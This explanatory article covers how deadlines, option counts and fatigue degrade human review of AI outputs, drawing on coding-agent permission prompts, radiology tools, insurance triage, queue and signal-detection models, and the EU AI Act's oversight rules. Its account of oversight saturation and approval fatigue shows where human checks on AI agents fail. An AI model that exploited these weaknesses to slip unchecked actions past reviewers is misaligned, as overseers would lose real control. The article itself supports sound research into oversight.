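# How Time Pressure, Many Options and Stress Affect People Who Review AI Outputs

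## What reviewers of AI outputs do, and what overload and deferral mean

In human review of AI outputs, also called human oversight, a person checks what an AI system produces and then accepts it, rejects it, corrects it or chooses among alternatives. The output can be a command that a program is about to run, a diagnosis, or a proposed decision on an insurance claim. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It divides the work into monitoring, which means watching what the system does and produces, and intervening, which includes correcting an output, halting a process and passing a case to somebody else.

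Laws, standards and company rules rely on human review of AI outputs, and they protect people only if the reviewer (also called an "overseer") can examine what they approve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on review in fields where anyone may submit material, identifies the weak point as the need for reviewers to keep this ability however much output there is. Short deadlines, many options and stressful work all reduce it. A reviewer under these conditions may put off the decision, approve the output without reading it, or read it and judge it wrongly, and each does a different kind of harm.

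### Three reviewing jobs

A software developer working with a coding agent probably makes the smallest decisions of any reviewer. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a step, carries it out with tools such as a command line, checks the result and repeats. Before some steps, it stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve that one action. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example in its documentation of a prompt that shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command (npm test) and four possible answers. The developer can approve once, approve and stop further prompts for commands of that kind, approve and hand later approvals to an automatic classifier, or refuse. A refusal normally ends the agent's turn, but if the developer types a reason, the agent receives it and continues.

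None of the four answers means "later", but a developer can defer the decision by leaving the prompt unanswered, since the command does not run without a reply. The prompts also vary a great deal in difficulty. Claude Code runs a fixed set of harmless commands, such as listing a directory, without a prompt. In manual mode, it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters because it cannot analyse them, so the developer always has to review the commands that are hardest to read.

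The physician's job involves more than the developer's. In the scenario that Gaube and colleagues use, an AI tool marks suspect regions on the head scan of a patient who may have bleeding inside the skull, and attaches a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor looks at the marks and the images and quickly decides whether to treat. The possible harms are missing a bleed, finding it late, and treating a patient who has none. The physician can override the tool or rewrite its report, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions afterwards. Unlike the developer, the physician has the raw evidence on the screen and is trained to read it without the tool.

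In the third job, an officer or clerk picks from a list of actions. In an invented example, an insurance clerk opens a claim and finds four actions ranked by an AI system: pay in full, pay in part, request documents, or refer to an investigator. These four are her choice set, meaning the options in front of a person for one decision. She has to compare them with one another as well as with the file. She also has to notice when the right action is missing from the list, which is harder than noticing that something on it is wrong.

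### Where overload comes from

Decision overload occurs when a person has more options, decisions or reading material than they can handle in the time given. A designer can change each separately. The clerk's difficulty is the number of options per decision, and it would grow if the system proposed fifteen actions. The developer always has about four answers to choose from, but the prompts keep coming, so the difficulty is the number of decisions per hour. Research on choice overload among shoppers covers only the number of options per decision, which is one reason to be careful about applying it to the developer.

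The physician with a long series of images has a lot to review for each decision, and anyone who tries to follow an agent closely has even more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what such a person would have to read: the model's written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other modules, and everything it produces along the way. This is a position paper that describes the load without measuring it, but the list shows how a single yes-or-no question can overload someone.

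Reducing one kind of load on a reviewer often increases another. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batch review, in which the person sees all the changes together after the agent finishes a unit of work, so there are fewer decisions but more to read for each. For consequential steps, they suggest that the agent offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation, which adds options. The "don't ask again" answer in Claude Code removes future decisions but makes the present one bigger, because a developer who picks it for `npm test` is approving every later command of that form in the same repository. Anyone who claims that a design reduces overload should therefore report the number of decisions, the amount to read for each, and the number of options.

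### Deferral and deference

English has one verb, "to defer", for two things a reviewer might do. Deferral means not deciding now: postponing, abstaining, keeping the current state of affairs or passing the case to someone else. Deference means going along with the AI's output. (Machine-learning researchers add to the confusion, since in their usage a model "defers" when it hands a case to a person.)

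Deferral takes extra time on every case, including the many where the AI was right, while deference saves that time but lets the AI's errors through. Suppose the tool in the scan example wrongly reports no bleeding. A physician who defers the decision leaves the report unsigned until a colleague has looked at the scan, and the patient waits. If the physician shows deference to the tool instead, they sign the report, and the patient may go home with a bleed.

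That contrast depends on the default, meaning what happens when nobody acts. If the insurer's software pays any claim left unanswered for 48 hours, a clerk who puts a claim aside for three days has approved it. For a bleeding patient, waiting is a treatment decision, and possibly the worst one. A count of postponed cases is therefore hard to interpret unless the default is known.

Deferral can be the right decision. Gaube and colleagues count escalation, which is deferring by passing a case to another person or team, among an overseer's proper interventions. A doctor who is unsure about a shadow on a scan should call the senior radiologist. But this adds to the senior radiologist's workload, and if everyone in a department escalates, that only shifts the overload to senior staff.

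### How a review goes wrong

When the reviewer does decide, there are four possible results. Deferral adds a column in which no verdict exists yet.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects or corrects | Reviewer defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output is faulty** | Miss | Fault caught | Fault held back, unless the default lets it through |
| **Output is sound** | Correct approval | False alarm | Sound work delayed |

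A miss lets a faulty output through, and a false alarm rejects a sound one. These terms come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer tells a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. This assumes that there is a fact about which outputs are faulty, as there is when the question is whether a patient has a bleed. Long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so faulty outputs are harder to separate from sound ones.

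Signal detection theory, as set out in the appendix to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), separates two properties of a reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. In the standard version, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects, F is the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer rejects 84% of the faulty outputs and 16% of the sound ones, while another rejects 50% and 2.3%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second needs stronger evidence before rejecting. A rise in approval rates under time pressure is therefore not enough to show that reviewers have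 become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, because they could instead be requiring more evidence before they reject.

The base rate of faults, the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty, matters just as much. If the reviewer with the 84% catch rate checks 100 outputs and 5 are faulty, on average she will catch 4.2 faults and wrongly reject 15.2 sound outputs. Nearly four in five of her rejections will be mistakes. If those mistakes annoy her colleagues or slow her work, she has a reason to raise her criterion, which would let more faults through.

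Automation bias means accepting a wrong automated output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A physician who misses a bleed that the tool also missed may be showing automation bias, or may have been unable to see it even without the tool. Telling these apart requires a comparison with physicians who read the same scans unaided.

### A queue that outruns its reviewer

In an invented example, an agent produces 120 outputs an hour, of which 5%, or 6, are faulty. A proper check takes 3 minutes, so one reviewer can check 20 outputs an hour. The example generously assumes that these checks are always correct. If the reviewer picks 20 outputs at random, they will find one faulty output on average. The other 100 will contain 5 on average, and they still have to be dealt with.

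If the reviewer postpones checking the outputs, no fault gets through. But after the agent has worked an eight-hour day, 800 outputs are waiting, 760 of them sound. Checking all 800 would take 40 hours, a full working week.

If the reviewer checks a random sample of 20 and releases the rest, 5 faults an hour get through, or 40 a day. But the organisation can use the sample to estimate the base rate. Finding 8 faults in a day's sample of 160 outputs puts it between about 2.5% and 10%, which is precise enough to judge whether the agent should be running at all. If a rule can pick out the riskier outputs to check, the reviewer will catch more than one fault in six, but the sample will be a less direct estimate of the base rate.

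If the reviewer checks 20 properly and approves the other 100 unread, the same 5 faults get through, but the log now shows 120 human approvals, and nobody reading it can tell which 20 outputs were checked. A reviewer might instead spend 30 seconds on every output. This works better than the 20 proper checks if it catches more than one fault in six. Whether it does has to be measured, and the answer surely differs between a test command and a brain scan.

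Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, call this condition oversight saturation, meaning that agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can keep up with, and scrutiny becomes superficial. They warn that it can persist for a long time before any visible failure, as in the example, where the 40 daily faults go unnoticed until one of them does damage. They blame automation bias and decision fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues similarly use the term "approval fatigue" for users who stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. The cause of that decline is disputed, and fatigue isn't needed to explain the example, because even a fully rested reviewer runs out of time at output number 20.

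*Flow-by-Flow* goes further and argues that where capacity is limited and reviewers or their organisations bear the consequences of errors, review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. The arithmetic supports this only if the backlog is not allowed to grow. An employer who tolerates a queue, or slows the agent to one output every three minutes, keeps real review but gets less output. Reid and colleagues similarly propose setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the work, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. In this example, keeping up by adding reviewers would take six people.

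### What European law expects

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the article names explicitly), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where the rule is deemed disproportionate. A second checker does not automatically improve oversight, because responsibility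 may diffuse between the two, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they worked through a hiring case with two designated overseers.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per person. The companion rule, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the organisation that uses the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves it free to organise its own resources. Staffing, which determined the outcome in the queue example, is therefore largely the employer's choice, unless "support" is interpreted broadly. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

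The duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, reports that the regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the amended text in *AI Act Documents*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Most systems already in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

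### The evidence and its main gap

Evidence on overloaded reviewers comes in several kinds. Theories of attention and effort predict when people will hurry or stop checking, but not how often they do. Experiments with shoppers and physicians isolate the effect of the number of options, and some also record postponed choices, but the participants are not reviewing AI outputs. In experiments with AI advice, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often participants fail to catch it. Records of deployed systems show what people do at work, but usually not whether the outputs they approved were sound. Surveys measure how stressful people find the work, and tests of particular designs show whether a change to the interface or workflow helps.

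Few studies measure deferral by people who review AI outputs, and experiments that require an answer on every trial don't allow it. Reid and colleagues want organisations to track measures that include the age of the approval queue and the escalation rate, both of which would capture deferral. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking review time, disagreement with the agent and requests for more information as warning signs, but not the number of cases set aside or passed on. An approval rate computed from answered prompts leaves out the unanswered ones.

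## Theories of why reviewers hurry, postpone or stop checking

A reviewer may rush a verdict because a deadline leaves no time for more evidence, or put it off because the options are hard to compare. They may skip a check because it takes more time or effort than it saves, or miss a fault because they are tired or have stopped expecting one. The remedy depends on the cause, so a rest break may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who thinks checking is a waste of time.

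### Deadlines and the evidence threshold

Evidence accumulation models describe a judgment as a running total of evidence. The reviewer takes in clues one at a time, some pointing to "faulty" and some to "sound", and answers when the total reaches a threshold on either side. A high threshold makes answers slow but accurate, because misleading clues have time to cancel out. But under a deadline, a reviewer who keeps the threshold high will sometimes run out of time before reaching an answer. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues explain in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014) that the best strategy is to lower the threshold as the deadline approaches, and to start earlier if the deadline is short or its timing is uncertain. Late answers then rest on less evidence and are more often wrong.

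According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, the running total of evidence starts closer to "no target" when targets are rare. A reviewer who expects sound outputs therefore starts closer to approval.

An invented example shows how a deadline mostly adds misses when a reviewer expects the AI to be right. Suppose the reviewer's running total of evidence drifts towards the correct answer at 1 unit per second, with random noise of the same size, and the thresholds lie 1 unit either side of zero. A reviewer who starts at zero misses 12% of faulty outputs and wrongly rejects 12% of sound ones. If a deadline halves the thresholds, both figures rise to 27%. If the reviewer instead starts 0.3 units towards approval, halving the thresholds raises misses from 23% to 62%, but wrongful rejections only from 6% to 8%.

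Experiments support the lower threshold. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* found lower thresholds under time pressure, but people also accumulated information faster, which made up for some of the lost time. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, greater time pressure reduced accuracy even on trials where participants took equally long to answer. Measuring only the seconds spent per review could therefore miss part of the harm.

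Psychologists built these models for quick, single judgments. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* used a task closer to review, in which participants agreed or disagreed with clinical advice. They accumulated evidence equally fast whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The model probably fits a permission prompt for a short command better than a long code change, where the reviewer repeatedly decides whether to keep reading.

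### Conflict between options

Some reviewers have enough time and evidence but still put off the decision. In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir argued that people delay when they lack a good reason to prefer one option. When each option is better on something that matters, choosing means giving something up, so people postpone the choice or look for alternatives. There is no such conflict when one option is at least as good as the others on everything. The theory came from experiments on everyday choices, which other researchers have since tried to repeat.

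Suppose the insurance clerk has only two possible actions, each scored out of 10. Paying the claim at once scores 8 for speed and 4 for protection against fraud, while requesting documents scores 5 and 7. If she weighs speed and protection equally, both actions total 12, and she has a reason to put the claim aside. If paying at once scored 8 and 7 instead, she would have no such reason. The number of options matters only indirectly, so she should be less likely to postpone when one of fifteen actions is clearly best than when two are evenly matched.

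Time pressure can reduce this kind of deferral. People in a hurry tend to stop weighing everything and use a simpler rule, such as picking the option that is best on the most important attribute. A clerk who considers only speed no longer feels a conflict and pays the claim at once, although the risk of fraud is as large as before.

The theory therefore predicts that a deadline will reduce deferral most when the options are close. When one option is clearly best, the clerk seldom defers anyway, and a deadline could make her defer more often if she runs out of time before noticing it. An employer who saw fewer postponed claims after introducing a time limit could not conclude that the decisions had improved.

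The form of the deadline should also matter. A limit of two minutes per claim pushes the clerk towards the simple rule, at least if she can't easily set the claim aside. If her target is thirty claims an hour, she can meet it by postponing the difficult ones, so she should defer close cases more often. These are inferences from the theory and would need to be tested with real reviewers.

### When a check costs more than it saves

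A reviewer who skips a check may simply be using their time well. Checking pays only if

p × q × L > c

where p is the base rate of faults, q is the chance that a check finds a fault that is there, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose that 1 output in 500 is faulty, a check takes 30 seconds and finds 80% of faults, and a missed fault takes 5 hours to fix. Each check then saves, on average, 0.002 × 0.8 × 18,000 = 28.8 seconds of repair time. That is less than the 30 seconds the check takes, so skipping it is sensible for this reviewer. If a missed fault takes 50 hours to fix, each check saves 288 seconds on average, and the reviewer should check every output.

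The decision to check also depends on who bears the loss L. A missed fault might create 50 hours of work for the employer, only 5 of which fall to the reviewer. The reviewer then has reason to skip a check that the employer would want. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap with a worker who decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to verify the result. The worker's gain is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can switch the best choice, sometimes to delegation with no verification. Because the worker in the model is fully rational, an abrupt drop in checking doesn't by itself show bias or fatigue.

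The inequality treats a check as all or nothing, but reviewers also choose how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that a fault is still undetected falls exponentially with time. In his example, finding a fault takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. Checking saves time overall if more than about 0.85% of outputs are faulty. The reviewer should spend about 9 minutes per output at a fault rate of 5%, and about 4 minutes at 2%. In both cases 0.85% of outputs still go out with a fault, because the reviewer checks for less time when the AI improves. This exact result depends on the assumed search curve and on the reviewer knowing the true fault rate.

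Reviewers rarely know how common faults are, and Lijo shows that underestimating the rate can waste more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes faults are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes of checking per output but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra faults. A reviewer who believes they are ten times more common loses only about 7 minutes. To establish with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, a reviewer would have to check 352 outputs in a row without finding a fault. The paper's trials used AI models as reviewers, and Lijo states that the results are not direct evidence about people.

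Some evidence from people supports the general idea. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found participants engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more noticeable. But the theory can be made to fit almost any behaviour afterwards by assuming a loss that makes skipping the check look sensible. A fair test has to set p, L or c beforehand and then change one of them.

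### What a queue does to the cost of checking

For a reviewer with a queue, c includes the delay to every case behind the current one. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, build this into a mathematical model. The reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it only if that probability exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, including the delay to others, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. The checking inequality has the same structure. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. More drafts pass unchecked, and those above the threshold get less time.

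The paper compares two workloads that arrive at the same rate, one with more high-risk drafts than the other. The reviewer checks any draft with an error risk above about 11% on the easier workload, but only those above about 33% on the riskier one. By the paper's formula, a draft with a 20% risk gets about 19 minutes of checking on the easier workload and none on the riskier one. Any given draft gets less checking when the drafts around it are riskier, because risky drafts need more checking and cause more rework, both of which lengthen the queue.

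The reviewers in that example are busy only about 50% of the time on the easier workload and 62% on the riskier one. Because tasks arrive at random, queues form well before the team is fully occupied, and the model's reviewers start to cut back on checking then. *Flow-by-Flow* uses a simpler condition, that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. This shows when the team can no longer review everything properly, but it doesn't capture the earlier decline in checking.

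The paper shows how growth affects the limit. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The paper calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, but it cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that gave examiners less time per application led them to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

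Missed errors can also lengthen waiting times. In a simulated example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks come back later for correction, so the average is 0.85 hours. Despite the lower average, people wait longer for the AI-assisted team when fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because the occasional long repair delays everyone behind it. None of these models has been fitted to reviewers' actual decisions; they describe what a sensible person would do under the stated assumptions.

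### Fatigue, falling vigilance and rare faults

According to fatigue theories, reviewers check less because their own condition changes, not because checking takes more time or effort. In decision fatigue, repeated choices reduce the effort a person puts into the next one. Reid and colleagues describe approval requests eroding scrutiny in this way until review becomes reflexive. A vigilance decrement is a decline in detection as a person spends longer watching, even if they have made few decisions. A developer who answers 200 prompts in an hour should suffer more from decision fatigue, and an operator who watches a quiet screen all afternoon should suffer more from a vigilance decrement.

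Much of the vigilance research applies poorly to reviewing documents or code. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in vigilance experiments look for brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until they move on. A radiologist whose attention lapses for a moment can therefore look again, which a participant who misses a brief signal can't do.

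Rarity also makes people miss a larger share of targets, which psychologists now call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) described it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", and their response criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift, presumably because it keeps confirming that targets are rare. Neither time limits nor professional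 experience made a reliable difference. Smaller studies found larger effects, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller. Most comparisons used target rates of 2% to 5%, well above the 1 in 500 in the checking example.

A higher criterion can be sensible when faults are rare. In the signal detection example, two reviewers had equal sensitivity, but the one with the lower criterion caught 84% of faults and the other caught 50%. Among 1,000 outputs with 10 faults, the first makes about 160 mistakes and the second about 28. The lower criterion is better only if a miss does at least 40 times as much harm as a false alarm. The low-prevalence effect may therefore be one way people save effort, perhaps without deciding to.

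*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when experiments include two kinds of target in the same task, people miss the rarer kind more often. Tiredness alone does not explain this, because a general loss of vigilance should affect both kinds.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) changed how common targets seemed. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Each student did one block of ordinary trials alone and another with 50 extra trials that gave feedback. One group saw a T in every extra trial, and the other saw one in half of them. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials when the extra trials were included, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common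 rather than from feedback alone. The benefit was greatest for the targets shown most often in the extra trials, and eye tracking showed no change in the criterion. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, so the mechanism is still unsettled.

### Telling economy from fatigue

Reviewers may stop checking because they are tired or because they expect checks to take more time than they save, and a log can look the same in both cases. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a check takes 30 seconds and a missed fault loses 5 hours. A reviewer starts out expecting 1 fault in 100 outputs and gives that belief the weight of 100 past cases. After n checks that find nothing, the estimate is 1 in (100 + n). Checking no longer saves time on average once the estimate falls below 1 in 480, which happens after 380 checks, or 3 hours and 10 minutes. The reviewer would then go from checking every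 output to checking none, without being tired.

A reviewer who stops checking may never start again, because they no longer collect the evidence that could change their mind. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), users learn the truth about an AI only when they verify its answers, while unchecked use gives them a noisier and overly optimistic impression.

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one condition at a time:

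| Change or measurement | Economy of effort | Fatigue | Rarity of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rest break | Reviewer still skips checks | Detection recovers | Detection stays low |
| More faults, same hours | Checking resumes once the reviewer notices | Little recovery | Detection improves |
| What the decline follows | The run of sound outputs | Time worked or decisions made | The run of sound outputs |

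A break is a fair test of fatigue only if the queue does not grow during it, since a longer queue leaves less time for each check. Fatigue can also change whether a check is worth the effort. If tiredness lengthens a check from 30 to 45 seconds, or makes it less likely to find the fault, a reviewer may sensibly stop checking and start again after lunch. Raising the loss from a missed fault late in the shift would help show whether tired reviewers can still find faults. If detection recovers without a rest, they could still find them but had judged the effort not worthwhile.

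In ordinary records, it is hard to separate the effect of time worked from the effect of a long run of sound outputs. A reviewer who handles 480 outputs in a day, with a fault rate of 1 in 500, will see no faulty output on about 38% of days, so on those days the run of sound outputs lasts the whole shift. If scrutiny declines over a session of prompts, either factor could therefore be the cause. To separate them, researchers would have to plant known faults at random times and compare reviewers who had worked equally long but met their last fault at different times.

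## Experiments with shoppers and physicians on the number of options

Much of the advice to show reviewers only a few options comes from research on shopping. According to the choice overload hypothesis, people who face too many options become less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they choose. Conflict theory instead attributes these effects to evenly matched options, however many there are. Psychologists have tested both ideas mostly on shoppers, who choose for themselves and can leave without buying anything. A reviewer usually decides for other people and eventually has to deal with the output. Physicians choosing a treatment are in a more similar position, and three teams have given them almost the same case with either one or two drugs to choose from.

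### Jam, chocolate and an average near zero

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) ran the best-known experiment at a tasting table in an upscale grocery store. The table held either 6 or 24 jams, and everyone who approached it received a coupon for $1 off a jam of that brand. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that the larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. Iyengar and Lepper also offered people 6 or 30 exotic chocolates. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed the choice more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those who chose from 6.

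Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Scheibehenne reran the jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket, and Greifeneder tried exotic chocolates in a laboratory, but neither found that the larger selection did any harm. Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average overload effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive values mean worse results with the larger set, so on average the size of the set made practically no difference.

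Some experiments still found large effects in both directions. People with expertise or clear preferences benefited from larger sets, so a long list of familiar actions might even help an experienced claims clerk. Published experiments found somewhat more overload than unpublished ones, which suggests journals favoured overload results because they were surprising. The larger sets had 34 options on average, far more than the four answers at a permission prompt.

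One comparison in the analysis tested time pressure, with only 21 people in each condition. Inbar and colleagues found an overload effect of 1.21 standard deviations when people chose chocolates under time pressure, and 0.08 without it. The effect under time pressure could plausibly be anything from about 0.3 to 2.2. A deadline may well make a long list harder to handle, but this experiment was too small to show by how much.

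Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results with 7,202 participants. They found a significant overall effect of choice overload once they accounted for four moderators, which are conditions that make an effect stronger or weaker. Overload was more likely when the task was difficult, when the set of options was complex, when people were unsure of their preferences, and when they mainly wanted to save effort. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, give time limits as an example of task difficulty and alternatives that are hard to compare as an example of complexity.

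The two analyses are compatible because an average effect near zero can include overload under some conditions and benefits under others. Applying these findings from shopping to the insurance clerk is an inference, but she would meet at least two of the four conditions if she had two minutes per claim and several closely matched actions to choose from. A long queue would also give her a reason to save effort. She should be less unsure of her preferences than a shopper if company policy specifies how to weigh speed against the risk of fraud.

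### Why purchase rates are a weak test

Researchers often test for overload by checking whether fewer people buy from the larger set. Dean and colleagues object that, without overload, more people should buy from the larger set because it is more likely to contain something they want. Suppose every shopper has the same independent chance of wanting each jam. If 30% want at least one of 6 jams, then 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, should want at least one of 24. Overload could cut the share who buy from 76% to 31%, and the usual test would miss it because 31% is still above 30%. Dean and colleagues admit that independence is a strong assumption, since someone who dislikes jam will turn down all 24. But a weaker form of the argument holds as long as tastes differ at all.

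The original jam experiment passed even this weak test, because sales fell. The experiments that found no effect are harder to interpret. Dean and colleagues identified 32 studies that measured overload by how often people kept a default, such as buying nothing. Of these, 20 compared the large set with only one small set.

In their own experiment, 1,832 online workers each made ten choices between a default of 7 points and one or more alternatives, with each point worth 50 cents. The alternatives were sums written in words, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven". Of the 12 alternatives, two were worth more than the default, one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Nine of each worker's choices used small sets of one or two alternatives, of which there were 78, and the other offered all 12.

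On average, 71% kept the default in the small sets and 22% in the large one. Comparing these averages, as is usual, is misleading because 55 of the 78 small sets contained nothing better than the default. The comparison shows no overload, yet in five small sets significantly fewer than 22% kept the default. So some people who would have switched to a better alternative in a small set kept the default in the large one, even though the better alternative was still there. Dean and colleagues estimated that people with consistent preferences would have kept the default at most about 10% of the time. They found signs of overload even when the number of alternatives rose from one to two.

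This task resembles review in some ways, because there is a best answer and each option takes effort to work out. But the researchers chose the task because it was likely to produce overload, so the result doesn't show how common overload is elsewhere. Some participants may also have skipped the sums because the reward was small, not because they were confused. The best alternative paid $1.50 more than the default, and each question had a one in ten chance of counting, so working out all 12 sums was worth at most 15 cents on average. A reviewer may likewise skip a check that takes more effort than it saves.

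A test with reviewers would face the same difficulty. Suppose the clerk postpones 40% of claims when she sees 3 proposed actions and 30% when she sees 12. The longer list may still overload her, because she may be postponing fewer claims only because it is more likely to contain the right action. To find out, researchers would have to give her many different short lists, including some with the right action, and check whether she misses that action more often among 12 options than among 3.

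### Feeling overloaded

Most experiments compare two set sizes, but *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) compared six. Each of 240 students saw 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 ceramic mugs, with 40 students for each number. The students rated and ranked the mugs as if they were buying one, then said how strongly they agreed with four statements about the decision. The more mugs they saw, the more they tended to agree that there were too many options, that the decision was overwhelming and that they were confused. Satisfaction rose up to 12 mugs and then fell.

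As the number of mugs rose from 4 to 12, students felt both more overloaded and more satisfied. If reviewers are similar, a complaint about too many options is weak evidence that they would prefer a shorter list. The experiment couldn't test whether people choose more accurately from a shorter list, because no mug was the correct answer.

The peak at 12 may not apply to other people. Madadi Asl and colleagues measured satisfaction with a single statement about whether students would choose their top-ranked mug if they were buying one. Age may also explain part of the difference in satisfaction, because 72.5% of those who saw 4 mugs were between 18 and 23, compared with 22.5% of those who saw 24. The researchers assume in their mathematical model that an optimal number exists, and they expect it to vary between people and tasks.

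### Postponing a choice

In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir measured deferral directly and found that people could become more likely to postpone a choice, look for alternatives or take the default when they were given more or better options. For instance, people deferred more when they had two options with a trade-off between them than when they had only one. They deferred less when one of the two options was clearly better.

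*A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson, 2023) casts doubt on these findings. The researchers went back to the published data and ran 40 replications with a total of 26,703 participants. Some repeated the original experiments directly, and others tested the same ideas in a different way. The researchers concluded that more work is needed to establish a robust link between conflict and deferral. People may still put off hard choices in everyday life, but an experimenter can't count on producing deferral by offering two evenly matched options. The prediction that the clerk will put aside closely matched claims is therefore less certain too.

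Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, even found the opposite pattern. They asked 603 online participants to imagine looking for an apartment. When the only one available cost $780 a month, 67.9% preferred to wait. When participants could also choose a slightly better located one for $820, 46.8% preferred to wait. In a repeat with 607 people, the second apartment cost $840, and adding it again lowered the share who waited, this time to 55%. As with the jams, a second apartment gives people another chance to find something they like, which may have outweighed any conflict.

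The importance of the decision had a more consistent effect. When a choice of retirement plan affected 80% of their retirement income, 87% of participants postponed it, compared with 69% when it affected 3%. In another experiment, participants chose between three career courses. Although waiting a month could bring no new information, 24.8% postponed the choice when it mattered greatly for their career, compared with 13.0% when it hardly mattered. Half of the participants would lose a $20 discount by waiting, but this made no significant difference. Importance had no reliable effect when participants chose between two apartments and one was both cheaper and better located.

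Krijnen and colleagues point out that taking longer over important decisions usually makes sense. It becomes a problem when waiting brings nothing useful. If reviewers behave the same way, the most consequential outputs will tend to end up at the back of the queue, and for a patient with a suspected bleed the delay itself does harm. But the participants were paid $0.10 to $0.20 to make imaginary choices, and the researchers offered "wait" as an explicit answer, which may have raised the overall rate of deferral. Physicians have training and protocols for urgent cases, so they may behave quite differently.

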